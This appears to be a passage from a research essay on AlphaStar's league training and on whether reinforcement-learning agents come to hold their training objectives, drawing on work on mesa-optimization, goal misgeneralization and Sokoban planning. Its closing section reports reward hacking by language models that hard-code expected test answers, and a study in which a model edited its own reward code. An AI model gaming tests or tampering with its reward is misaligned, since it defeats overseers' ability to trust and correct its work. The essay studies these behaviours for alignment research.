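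| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or older copies of them | All past players |
| When the league saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player, or after 2 billion steps |
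| After saving | Carries on training | Goes back to the network trained on human games | Has a 25% chance of going back to that network |

If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% of its training reserved for them went to matches between current main agents, bringing those matches to half of its training. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about eleven hours. At that rate, a main exploiter had less than a day to find a weakness before it was reset to a version trained to imitate human play.

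A new main exploiter could easily lose every match against a main agent that had trained for weeks, and a player that always loses learns little from the result. When the exploiter's chance of winning was below 20%, it apparently played half its matches against older copies of the main agents, which were easier to beat.

### How the league chose opponents

Within the set of past players, the system favoured some opponents over others. Vinyals and colleagues call this prioritised fictitious self-play. In ordinary fictitious self-play, an agent meets all past players equally often, which wastes many matches on opponents it nearly always beats. The prioritised version draws opponent B for agent A with probability

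P(A meets B) = f(P(A beats B)) / Σ_C f(P(A beats C))

where the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The function f turns A's chance of winning, x, into a weight. The researchers used two such functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first weighting function, which was the default, gives the most weight to the opponents that A finds hardest, and a larger p strengthens this preference. The second gives the most weight to opponents of about A's own strength, and the league used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

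If an agent beats three possible opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, f_hard with p = 2 gives them weights of 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. The weights add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71%, of the matches.

| Opponent | Chance of beating it | Equal shares | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old main agent | 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
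| Recent main agent | 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| League exploiter | 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The difference is much larger in a league of hundreds. A main agent might face 900 past players, beating 899 of them in 95% of matches and losing to the other, an exploiter, in 90%. With equal shares, it would meet the exploiter about once in 900 matches, so ignoring the problem would barely lower its overall win rate. With f_hard and p = 2, the exploiter would take up 26% of its matches until the agent learned to deal with it.

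### One win reward, several objectives

All twelve agents received the same undiscounted reward for the match result. Their objectives still differed, because an agent's expected reward depends on whom it plays:

J(π) = Σ_B q(B) · E[result of π against B]

q(B) is the share of policy π's matches that are against opponent B. Two agents with the same reward but different values of q maximise different quantities.

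In an invented example, an early rush beats the current main agent 95% of the time, because that agent defends badly against it, but beats each of two other players only 20% of the time. A balanced strategy beats each of the three 60% of the time. If there are no draws, the expected reward is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

| Strategy | Against the current main agent only | Against all three equally |
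|---|---|---|
| Early rush | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training would push a main exploiter towards the rush and an agent with mixed opponents towards the balanced strategy, even though the game scores a win the same way for both. The main agents' objective also changed as they learned, because f_hard reduced an opponent's share of their matches once they could beat it. Vinyals and colleagues say this roughly maximises an agent's result against its hardest opponent, whereas equal shares would maximise its average result.

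DeepMind's October post called playing to win "insufficient" and described exploiters as focusing on helping the main agent by exposing its flaws. The designers included exploiters for this purpose, but an exploiter earned nothing when a main agent improved, and if anything its own reward fell. The main agent benefited because the league added the exploiter to its opponents. These facts don't establish what the exploiter's network was itself aiming at.

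The players' results against one another suggest that the roles produced different kinds of play. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next at least 70% of the time. They counted about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap arises because there were more possible groups of three with an exploiter than without, about thirty times as many if each main agent saved a copy every 2 billion steps. But the cycles were about 15,000 times as common. The exploiters also tried new combinations of units much faster than the main agents did.

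Besides the opponents, resets and rewards are also possible causes. Exploiters were repeatedly reset to the imitation-trained network, which gave them many fresh starts from which to find a different strategy, while main agents were never reset. Main agents were also the only ones with a second source of reward.

### Rewards for following human strategies

An agent that learns only from wins tends to stick with what it already does well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages the change before the agent learns to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build and use aircraft effectively.

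Main agents received a strategy to follow, summarized by a statistic, z, extracted from a recorded human game. The statistic contains the player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units made) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an input, and the agent earned extra reward for matching it.

The extra reward for the build order depended on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the agent's order into the human player's. The extra reward for the list depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. Each type of extra reward was active only 25% of the time. Each also had its own value estimate, to keep predictions of winning separate from predictions of how closely the agent would follow z.

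When one of these rewards was active, an agent could be rewarded for carrying out a strategy even if it lost. The researchers drew the strategy, z, at random from human games, so it might not suit the opponent. This made the main agents practise a wide range of openings, including some they would have abandoned early if they had been rewarded only for winning.

A penalty also kept the agents close to human play. Throughout reinforcement learning, the training objective penalised an agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained policy. The penalty worked continually and did not depend on z. Leaving out a smaller term that encouraged varied actions, a main agent's training objective was roughly

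match result + rewards for following z, when active − penalty for departing from human play

Agents could also train without z and choose their own strategy. The main agents played this way on Battle.net, so the rewards for following z could affect those matches only through what the network had already learned.

The same mechanism can permanently assign an agent one strategy. To test the league, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 17 hand-picked strategies by fixing z. These included early flying units and the "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive gun towers next to the opponent's base at the start of the game. These fixed strategies are the closest thing in the published work to the unit-building objective of January. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on, although they had never trained against them.

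### What the ablations measured

The researchers ran ablations, smaller experiments with parts of the system removed, to see which parts mattered. These experiments used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and at most 10 billion steps. The researchers measured strength as an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. The first comparison added the exploiter roles one at a time.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents |
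|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| With main exploiters | 1693 |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1824 |

Adding exploiters in two steps raised the rating by 153 and 131 points. This supports the claim that exploiters make main agents stronger, but it does not show how much of the gain came from their objectives, because adding exploiters also increases the number of agents in training and the variety of opponents. A fairer test would have replaced the exploiters with the same number of extra main agents.

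The test agents may also have given the full league an advantage. They included the 17 fixed strategies, 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full training run. Only main agents trained with league exploiters had practised against that kind of opponent.

A cleaner comparison kept the reward and the type of agent the same and changed only how the system chose opponents. Agents that trained by self-play alone reached a rating of 1519, nearly the same as the 1540 for agents that trained on an even mixture of self-play and games against prioritised past players. But the self-play agents were much more prone to forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. Averaged over training, their lowest win rate against any of their own past versions was 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that also met past players.

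The third set of experiments added the uses of human data step by step.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained network | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1540 |

Reinforcement learning on the match result added only 84 points to an agent that could already play, compared with 464 when the penalty was in place. Both runs used the same win reward, so an accurate reward for winning was not enough for these agents to improve much, at least within 10 billion steps. The rewards and inputs based on z added another 140 points, about as much as each type of exploiter added.

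These figures fit the idea that a limited learner can win more by training on an objective other than winning. They do not separate the effect of rewarding agents for following z from the effect of giving them z as an input. That would have required testing agents that received z but earned no reward for following it.

### Exploiters with narrower starting points

The league needed a lot of computation, and researchers with fewer computers found that its exploiters worked less well. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese technology company Tencent rebuilt the method for the Zerg race, generating games at a seventy-third of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league produced few kinds of unit. With shorter training periods, exploiters that were repeatedly reset to the imitation-trained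 network could not catch up with a main agent that trained continuously.

Han and colleagues responded with three new kinds of exploiter. Each "specific exploiter" began from one of six networks that the researchers had trained further on human games featuring a particular unit or tactic, such as an early attack with worker units. A larger penalty kept each one near its starting policy. The paper describes their rewards inconsistently, as only the match result in one passage and as the match result plus rewards for following z in another.

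The other two kinds kept the skills of earlier exploiters. At each reset, an "evolutionary exploiter" copied whichever of its predecessors had the best win rate against the main agent. An "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" copied a predecessor that won between 20% and 50% of the time, choosing the one closest to 50%. If none qualified, it started again from imitation. The aim was to give the main agent opponents slightly weaker than itself but still able to beat it.

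Evolutionary exploiters brought selection by results back into the league, but they selected networks without changing the networks' rewards. When these exploiters reset too often, they filled the league with similar strong players, and the main agent's value estimates changed sharply. The final league used adaptive evolutionary exploiters.

After 57 days, the main agent beat two Master league players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The researchers had also added hand-written game rules to guide training and changed the learning algorithm near the end, so these results do not show what the new exploiters contributed.

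### Exploiters with assigned strategies

In 2023 another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, also found that exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent in their smaller reconstruction of AlphaStar (*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*). Vinyals and colleagues had seen main exploiters get worse too, and took it as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Huang and colleagues thought that the exploiters were failing to find weaknesses that still existed. They pointed out that some Grandmasters had beaten AlphaStar easily on Battle.net with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush.

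Those defeats show that weaknesses remained, but the two explanations are compatible, because a main agent can be robust against every strategy an exploiter is likely to find in a day and still lose to one it never met in training.

AlphaStar's exploiters had trained without z. Huang and colleagues kept some of these and gave most of the others a strategy from a set of 193 taken from human games. The system tracked two numbers for each strategy: how often the main agent won when told to follow it, and how far the main agent strayed from it. At each reset, an exploiter took one of three forms:

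- In 20% of cases, it trained without an assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar.
- In 30%, it started as a copy of the current main agent and practised one of the strategies with which that agent won most often. This was meant to reveal mistakes in the detailed control of units.
- In 50%, it started from imitation and practised one of the strategies that the main agent followed least accurately. This was meant to reveal gaps in the main agent's knowledge of strategy.

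The third form exposed a flaw in AlphaStar's reward for following z. Agents earned most of the reward by building the common units in the build order and leaving out the critical ones. Suppose a 20-item order contains 17 ordinary items and three that make the strategy work. An agent that builds only the 17 has an edit distance of 3, so it scores well without carrying out the strategy.

To prevent this, Huang and colleagues rewarded each correct item only until the first mistake and added a training term that pushed the network towards the item it had missed. They tested six rarely used build orders and measured how often an agent made the final item correctly once it had completed everything before it. The rate was 0 for all six orders with AlphaStar's reward, and between 50% and 80% with the new training.

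The assigned strategies also helped the main agents. After five days, the researchers played the main agents from different versions of the league against one another and recorded each agent's worst win rate. The worst win rate was 6% for the AlphaStar reconstruction, 12% when exploiters received strategies at random, and 21% when they received them by the rules above. All these leagues used the same computing resources, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of an exploiter's objective than AlphaStar's ablations are.

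The full system reached 50%, but it also gave agents a model for predicting the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting that made those predictions more accurate. Its main agent played 20 matches against each of three professionals and won 10, 12 and 10. The professionals could study replays between matches, and the agent's win rate fell as they became more familiar with it.

### An exploiter rewarded for worrying its opponent

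A main exploiter normally has to wait until the end of a match to find out whether it has done well. Its opponent, however, is a trained network with its own estimate of how the match is going. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used that estimate as an additional reward:

exploiter's reward = R − αγ · max_a Q(s′, a)

R is the ordinary reward from the game, and γ is the discount factor. Q(s′, a) is the opponent's estimate of its own future reward if it takes action a in the next state, s′, so the maximum is its estimate for the action it rates highest. The coefficient α sets the size of the extra reward, which stops when the match ends. In the largest experiment, a win gave a reward of 10 and α was 0.01. If the opponent's highest estimate fell from +5 to −5, the extra reward rose from about −0.05 to +0.05 per step.

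This is close to a potential-based reward in which a state's potential is −α times the opponent's estimate, but it does not subtract the previous state's potential, as the shaping theorem requires. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may change as a result. An exploiter could in principle collect reward by keeping its opponent in a bad position without finishing the match. To guard against this, Bairamian and colleagues shifted the extra reward down so that it was never positive. They also considered the risk acceptable because only exploiters trained on the extra reward, while the main agent kept the plain reward for winning.

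One experiment compared four kinds of main exploiter in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game. One learned only from the result of each duel, and another also had the new reward. An "aggressive" exploiter earned extra reward for each hit, and a "defensive" one lost reward each time it was hit. Within 24 hours, the exploiter with the new reward learned to beat successive main agents 11 times in each of three runs. The aggressive and defensive exploiters each did so 9 times in their best runs.

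All four main agents trained on the same win reward but turned out very differently. The table shows how often the agent in each row beat the agent in each column over 1,000 duels.

| Main agent trained against | Result-only | New reward | Defensive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result-only exploiter | – | 20% | 67% | 24% |
| Exploiter with the new reward | 80% | – | 70% | 66% |
| Defensive exploiter | 33% | 30% | – | 21% |
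| Aggressive exploiter | 76% | 34% | 79% | – |

The defensive exploiter learned faster than the result-only one but produced a weaker main agent. This may be because an opponent trained to avoid hits gives the main agent little practice against attacks. The comparison used only the best run of each kind, so the exact percentages may not be typical. A simple hand-written reward also did better than the new one in a boxing game, where landing punches is nearly the same as winning.

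### Who chose the objectives

Results in the published AlphaStar league determined which opponents an agent met, when the system saved a copy of it, and when an exploiter could restart, whereas in Capture the Flag they determined which event weights were kept. AlphaStar's results never changed the reward for a win, turned a main agent into an exploiter, or altered the number of agents in each role. Vinyals and colleagues mention that the Capture the Flag system evolved rewards to work out which actions deserved credit.

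Huang and colleagues let the training system help choose which strategy an exploiter would practise, using win rates. But the system could choose only from 193 human strategies, by rules the researchers had written.

Selection on overall wins would probably not have produced exploiters. In the invented example, the early rush wins 95% of its matches against the current main agent but only 45% across all three opponents, while the balanced strategy wins 60%. A rule like the one in Capture the Flag would tend to replace the rushing agent with a copy of the balanced one, even if the main agent needed to practise against the rush. AlphaStar's designers reserved nine of the twelve places in training for exploiters, so exploiters did not have to compete with main agents for a place.

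## Whether the trained agents hold these objectives themselves

In both Capture the Flag and AlphaStar, the objectives belonged to the training process. After training, an agent could keep pursuing one only if its network represented the objective and used it to choose actions. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, partly because they disagree about what a reward does.

### The internal reward as the agent's goal

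Jaderberg and colleagues followed ordinary usage in reinforcement learning when they wrote of the agents' internal goals. Roughly 600,000 updates shape a Capture the Flag agent's policy, nearly all of them aimed at increasing its internal reward, so it is natural to say that the agent is after that reward. The description is also useful, because someone who knows that an agent gets a large internal reward for tagging can predict that further training will probably make it tag more.

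An agent's internal reward is better described as its training target than as its goal. When a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network, it sometimes also made a small change to an event weight. When it did, the two agents had the same network but different internal rewards. If the internal reward were the goal, the copy's goal would have changed before anything in its network had. The copy's policy would gradually adjust to the new target through training.

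A defender of the goal view could reply that an agent's goal is the reward its network has had time to adapt to. That is reasonable, but it makes the goal a fact about the network, and we can't establish such a fact by reading the event weights.

AlphaStar raises a similar problem. Its main agents trained partly on rewards for following a human strategy, z, but played on Battle.net without one, so following z could not have been their goal in those matches. Winning is a better candidate, since all twelve agents in the league trained on it. But frequent wins would not show that an agent was aiming to win, because an exploiter that knew only one early rush would also have won often against the right opponent just by repeating it.

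### Reward as something that shapes the policy

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the goal view gets the role of reward wrong. In his account, a reward changes the network to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, but does not put the idea of reward into it.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its responses to them. If the robot later works out that the button delivers reward, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened choices made for the sake of reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

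Turner points out that selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward, so it need not produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things. Proofs that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward assume far more thorough exploration than real agents carry out.

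In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. The Capture the Flag agents trained this way, as did AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, as recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Some programs, for example, estimate the future reward from each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate.

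Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Turner's essay in a comment about policy-gradient methods. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing "actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. He thought limited exploration would not prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

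In Capture the Flag, the reward matched the rewarded events exactly, and agents could not tamper with it. An agent that pursued flags and tags in proportion to their weights would have earned as much reward as one that pursued reward itself, except when PBT changed a weight. The reward-pursuing agent could then have adapted sooner by noticing which events now gave more reward. That advantage was probably tiny, since the changes were small and agents had plenty of time to adjust. Christiano's argument therefore applies only weakly to these agents, although it may matter a great deal for systems whose rewards match the rewarded events less closely.

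### A learned goal that matches neither level

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching.

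"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes how training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. The network's own objective is the mesa-objective, and the criterion that training uses to select networks is the base objective. The paper also defines a behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's actions appear to maximise. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so finding an objective that fits an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent uses it.

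The Capture the Flag system in effect had two base objectives, internal reward and winning, and a goal inside the network could match one of them or neither. To illustrate the last possibility, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze. Every door in training is red, so seeking doors and seeking red objects would both earn full reward. If the experimenters then paint the doors blue and add other red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects. The red and blue bases on DeepMind's indoor maps create the same kind of ambiguity.

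One of the paper's authors later commented that it already contained Turner's main point. Turner replied that the paper still calls reward an objective, whereas he regards reward as a schedule of updates that need not express any goal.

One objection to Hubinger and colleagues is that these game agents may not search at all. The Capture the Flag network had no built-in planning procedure. Its memory could in principle carry out a search over several steps, but DeepMind did not test for one. AlphaStar's network also chose actions without a built-in search through future moves.

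The definition may also be too narrow. An agent could represent having the flag and steer towards it by learned rules, without comparing plans. Such an agent would have an agent-held objective without being an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Event weights as training settings

One can also interpret an agent's event weights without attributing goals to the agent. Jaderberg and colleagues had PBT copy and alter these weights in the same way as the learning rate, which nobody would describe as something the agent wants. On this view, a high weight on pick-ups is a setting that helps training, and a fall in that weight means only that a different setting now works better.

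This fits the earlier experiments in which a small penalty on every step helped agents mainly by making them explore. It fits AlphaStar's rewards for following z even better, because their purpose was to give the agents practice with more strategies.

But the relative sizes of the event weights affect which policy counts as better, whereas the learning rate affects how fast a policy changes. Agents that differ only in learning rate are trained by the same standard, even if one gets stuck. Agents with different weights may never settle on the same behaviour, however long they train. The weights also affect the finished agent slightly, because its network still receives the reward from the previous step. So the weights are a reasonable guide to what an agent will tend to do. The deflationary view is right only in that this does not make them the agent's goals.

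### What DeepMind found inside the agents

The Capture the Flag network's value estimate is the most tempting evidence that the agent holds a goal, because a network that predicts its reward might seem to care about it. Jaderberg and colleagues charted the estimate beside the internal reward the agent later collected, to show that the network had learned to predict its return.

In this network, however, the value estimate and the policy are separate outputs computed from the same internal variables. The value estimate does not feed into the choice of action, so deleting it from a finished agent would not change the agent's moves. AlphaStar's value estimate was even further removed from play, because in training it used information about the opponent that the agent did not have during a match.

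The policy does receive the reward from the previous step, but the agent may use it only as information, for example as a sign that a distant teammate has captured the flag.

The probes are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts. One question was whether the agent would soon be in the opposing base. A correct answer may not reflect an intention, because 20 frames is at most about 1.3 seconds and the agent's current direction may be enough to predict where it will be.

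Jaderberg and colleagues recorded the network's activity but did not alter the parts that their probes identified. They never switched on the neuron that responds when a teammate has the flag, for example, to see whether the agent would act as an escort. That neuron might have no effect on the agent's actions.

The agents' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether they hold these objectives. They played well on unfamiliar maps, including some larger than any in training, and in teams of one to four, which suggests they learned something more flexible than a memorised route. But after six hours on one complex map, two professional games testers could consistently beat a pair of agents by working out the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every match, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents' reliance on preferred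 routes suggests habit, although an agent that was pursuing the flag could also be bad at anticipating opponents.

### A lead near the end of a match

To find out what an agent is pursuing, an experimenter needs a situation in which the possible goals would lead to different actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix final goals with the means of achieving them. Event weights are an example, since a pick-up is a means to a capture, and a capture is a means to winning. For most of a match, pursuing pick-ups and captures also helps an agent win, but near the end it may not.

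Suppose a team leads by one capture with time for one more play. If it stays back, the score doesn't change and the team wins. If it attacks, it has a 0.5 chance of making a capture and an independent 0.3 chance of conceding one. On average, attacking improves the score margin by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so an agent that values the margin attacks.

Attacking puts the win at risk only if the team concedes without capturing, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and leaves the scores level. With ties broken at random, as in DeepMind's outer objective, the chance of winning after an attack is 0.85 + 0.15 / 2 = 0.925. Staying back guarantees the win, so an agent that values winning stays back.

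The table adds the same choice at two other scores.

| Score before the play | Chance of winning if the team stays back | Chance of winning if it attacks | Average change in margin from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ahead | 1.000 | 0.925 | +0.2 |
| Level | 0.500 | 0.600 | +0.2 |
| One behind | 0.000 | 0.175 | +0.2 |

An agent that values winning attacks unless it is ahead. An agent that values the margin always attacks.

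An agent that values its internal reward might make the same choice at every score. If it gets c for a capture by its own team and loses d for a capture by the opponents, attacking is worth 0.5c − 0.3d, ignoring discounting and other events. With both weights at 1, this is 0.2. If the penalty for conceding doubles to 2, it becomes −0.1, and the agent stays back at every score, even when that guarantees defeat. So a single cautious decision with a lead is weak evidence that an agent values winning, and stronger evidence would have to show that its choice changes with the score.

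Reinforcement learning gave the Capture the Flag agents no direct incentive to protect leads or take risks when behind, because their rewards did not depend on the score. Population-based training could still have favoured this behaviour, because it copied networks that won more matches, and a network that happened to protect its leads would win more. If the trained agents did play this way, selection on wins would have shaped their policies in a way that the event weights could not.

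AlphaStar was trained directly on the result of each game, so it had an incentive to play safely when ahead and take chances when behind. StarCraft has no running score of captures, but an experimenter could test for this behavior by varying the size of each army and offering the agent a risky attack. Adjusting its play would show that AlphaStar's training had worked as intended, but not whether the network represented winning or had learned separate habits for strong and weak positions.

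### Testing a finished agent

The late-lead test would use agents whose networks no longer change. The experimenter would stage many nearly identical positions with little time left, vary only the score, and count how often the agents attack. The agents would face the same scripted opponents each time, so that changes in the opponents' behaviour don't affect the result. The experimenter would also need to measure the real chances of scoring and conceding, because the best choice depends on them.

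However, an agent may lack the information this test depends on. Jaderberg and colleagues list team, shield and flag status as the information players see on screen, and don't mention a score or clock. An agent might have to remember each capture and keep track of the time itself. An agent that attacked while leading might value the margin, or it might value winning but have no record that it was ahead. The experimenter should first check whether the score and the time remaining can be read from the network's memory. If they can't, the test provides little evidence about the agent's goal.

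Another test would change the reward number the network receives but leave the game unchanged. For example, the experimenter could replace the usual reward with zero when an agent picks up the flag. If the agent keeps looking for the flag, it was using the reward to tell whether it had picked it up. If it heads home as usual, it did not need the reward for that. Neither result would show that the agent values the reward.

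To test whether an agent pursues the reward signal itself, the experimenter could adapt Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. One room would produce a large reward input without any game event, and the real flag would produce none. An agent that kept going back to the room and ignored the flag would be pursuing the reward signal. The agent's network has a memory, so the agent could discover the change within a match even with learning switched off. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because training never gave the agent practice at finding new sources of reward.

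Changing the network's value signal is harder. Altering the final estimate would not affect the agent's actions, so the experimenter would have to alter the internal variables that the value estimate and the policy share. For example, an agent might have to choose between a corridor that leads to the flag and one that leads to an empty room. If the experimenter raised the predicted value whenever the agent faced the empty room, and the agent then went there, that would suggest it was choosing by predicted reward. But the same change could also affect what the agent sees or remembers. Random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance had a similar effect.

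DeepMind does not report any of these three tests, but researchers have carried out related ones on other agents.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguished between goals that agents might have learned by changing the game after training (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which agents earned reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so they had kept their skills but were no longer using them to get the coin.

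Another of their games is closer to Capture the Flag. Agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents collected keys they had no use for. Training had produced a tendency to collect keys, even though the reward was for opening chests.

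A weight on pick-ups could make this kind of mistake more likely in Capture the Flag, because it rewards the means directly. But removing the weight would not rule out the mistake. These experiments also show only what the agents did. A network that represented the end of the CoinRun level as an outcome would run right, and so would one that had only learned to keep going right.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

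Researchers have since looked inside game-playing networks to find out what controls their actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network had no built-in model of the game, but it performed better when it had extra time to process the board.

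The researchers trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, so the network's plan may have improved during the wait.

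The researchers then altered the agent's plans in 400 specially made levels. In 200 of them, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other 200, it could push a box along a short or a long route. At each square on the short route, the researchers added the pattern of activity that their probes associated with never using that square. They also added the pattern for setting off along the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, both with these patterns and with random patterns of similar size.

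| Layer of the network altered | Long path, probe patterns | Long path, random patterns | Long box route, probe patterns | Long box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Bush and colleagues found information about future moves in the network. When they changed that information, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The Capture the Flag analysis did not include this kind of intervention.

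Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. They analysed another Sokoban agent of the same design and found that particular parts of its memory, called channels, store the directions in which boxes and the agent will move. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

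To check that the agent relied on these plans, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 channels that store routes reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing it from a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. They found the same kind of mechanism in four more networks they had trained separately.

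These results make it plausible that reinforcement learning can produce something like the search that Hubinger and colleagues described. It is still debatable whether the Sokoban network has a goal. The targets act as end points for its search, which is more than anyone has found in the Capture the Flag agents. But when Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, it still solved the level, so their intervention had left the end points unchanged. A more direct test would be to make the network represent a target on an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

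Plans are also unusually easy to find in Sokoban, because the player sees the whole board and each part of the network's memory corresponds to a square on it. A Capture the Flag agent sees a first-person view of a map that changes every match, so its plans, if it has any, will be harder to find. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether agents with a general design learn to plan in every kind of game.

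### Measuring goal-directedness

It is sometimes possible to measure how strongly an agent pursues a task without knowing how its network works. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use of the agent's abilities scores 1, which gives a measure of the form

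goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

An agent can score 1 for goal-directedness on a task it does badly if it lacks the ability to do better. Suppose a Capture the Flag agent wins 81% of matches from a certain position. Random play wins 60%, and an agent with the same skills that always used them to win would win 95%. The agent's goal-directedness towards winning is then (81 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.6. If its goal-directedness towards increasing the score margin were 0.9, it would be making better use of its skills to increase the margin than to win.

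The language models in these experiments receive the task as part of their input, so it is clear which goal to measure. AlphaStar's main agents were in a similar position when they received a strategy, z. The Capture the Flag agents never received a stated task, so an experimenter would have to test several candidate goals. Most of these would get similar scores in ordinary matches. The measure would help most in positions like the late lead, where the best action depends on the goal.

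A high score also does not show how the agent achieves it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) investigated this in models moving through a grid towards a goal. Probes estimated the length of a model's planned route with a median error of one step, but were exactly right in less than a fifth of cases.

The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. They moved the agent or the goal in a second version of the grid and copied activity from one layer at a time. The model's chosen action never changed in 456 attempts. This does not prove that the model ignored the goal's position, because the information may be spread over several layers, but it does show that reading information from a network can be very different from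 finding what controls its actions.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often find unintended ways to score well. A model asked to write a working program may instead write one that contains the expected answer to each test. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, but it is not clear evidence of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Passing the tests earns the reward, so the model could be aiming at either. It could also have learned a habit of writing whatever satisfies tests.

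Tampering with the reward is a better test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it did in fewer than one in 500 of roughly 33,000 trials. That rate is low for a model whose training had encouraged cheating, and it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably makes agents pursue reward. But tampering is only one way to pursue reward, and a model could care about reward without ever editing the code, for example because it had not noticed that it could.

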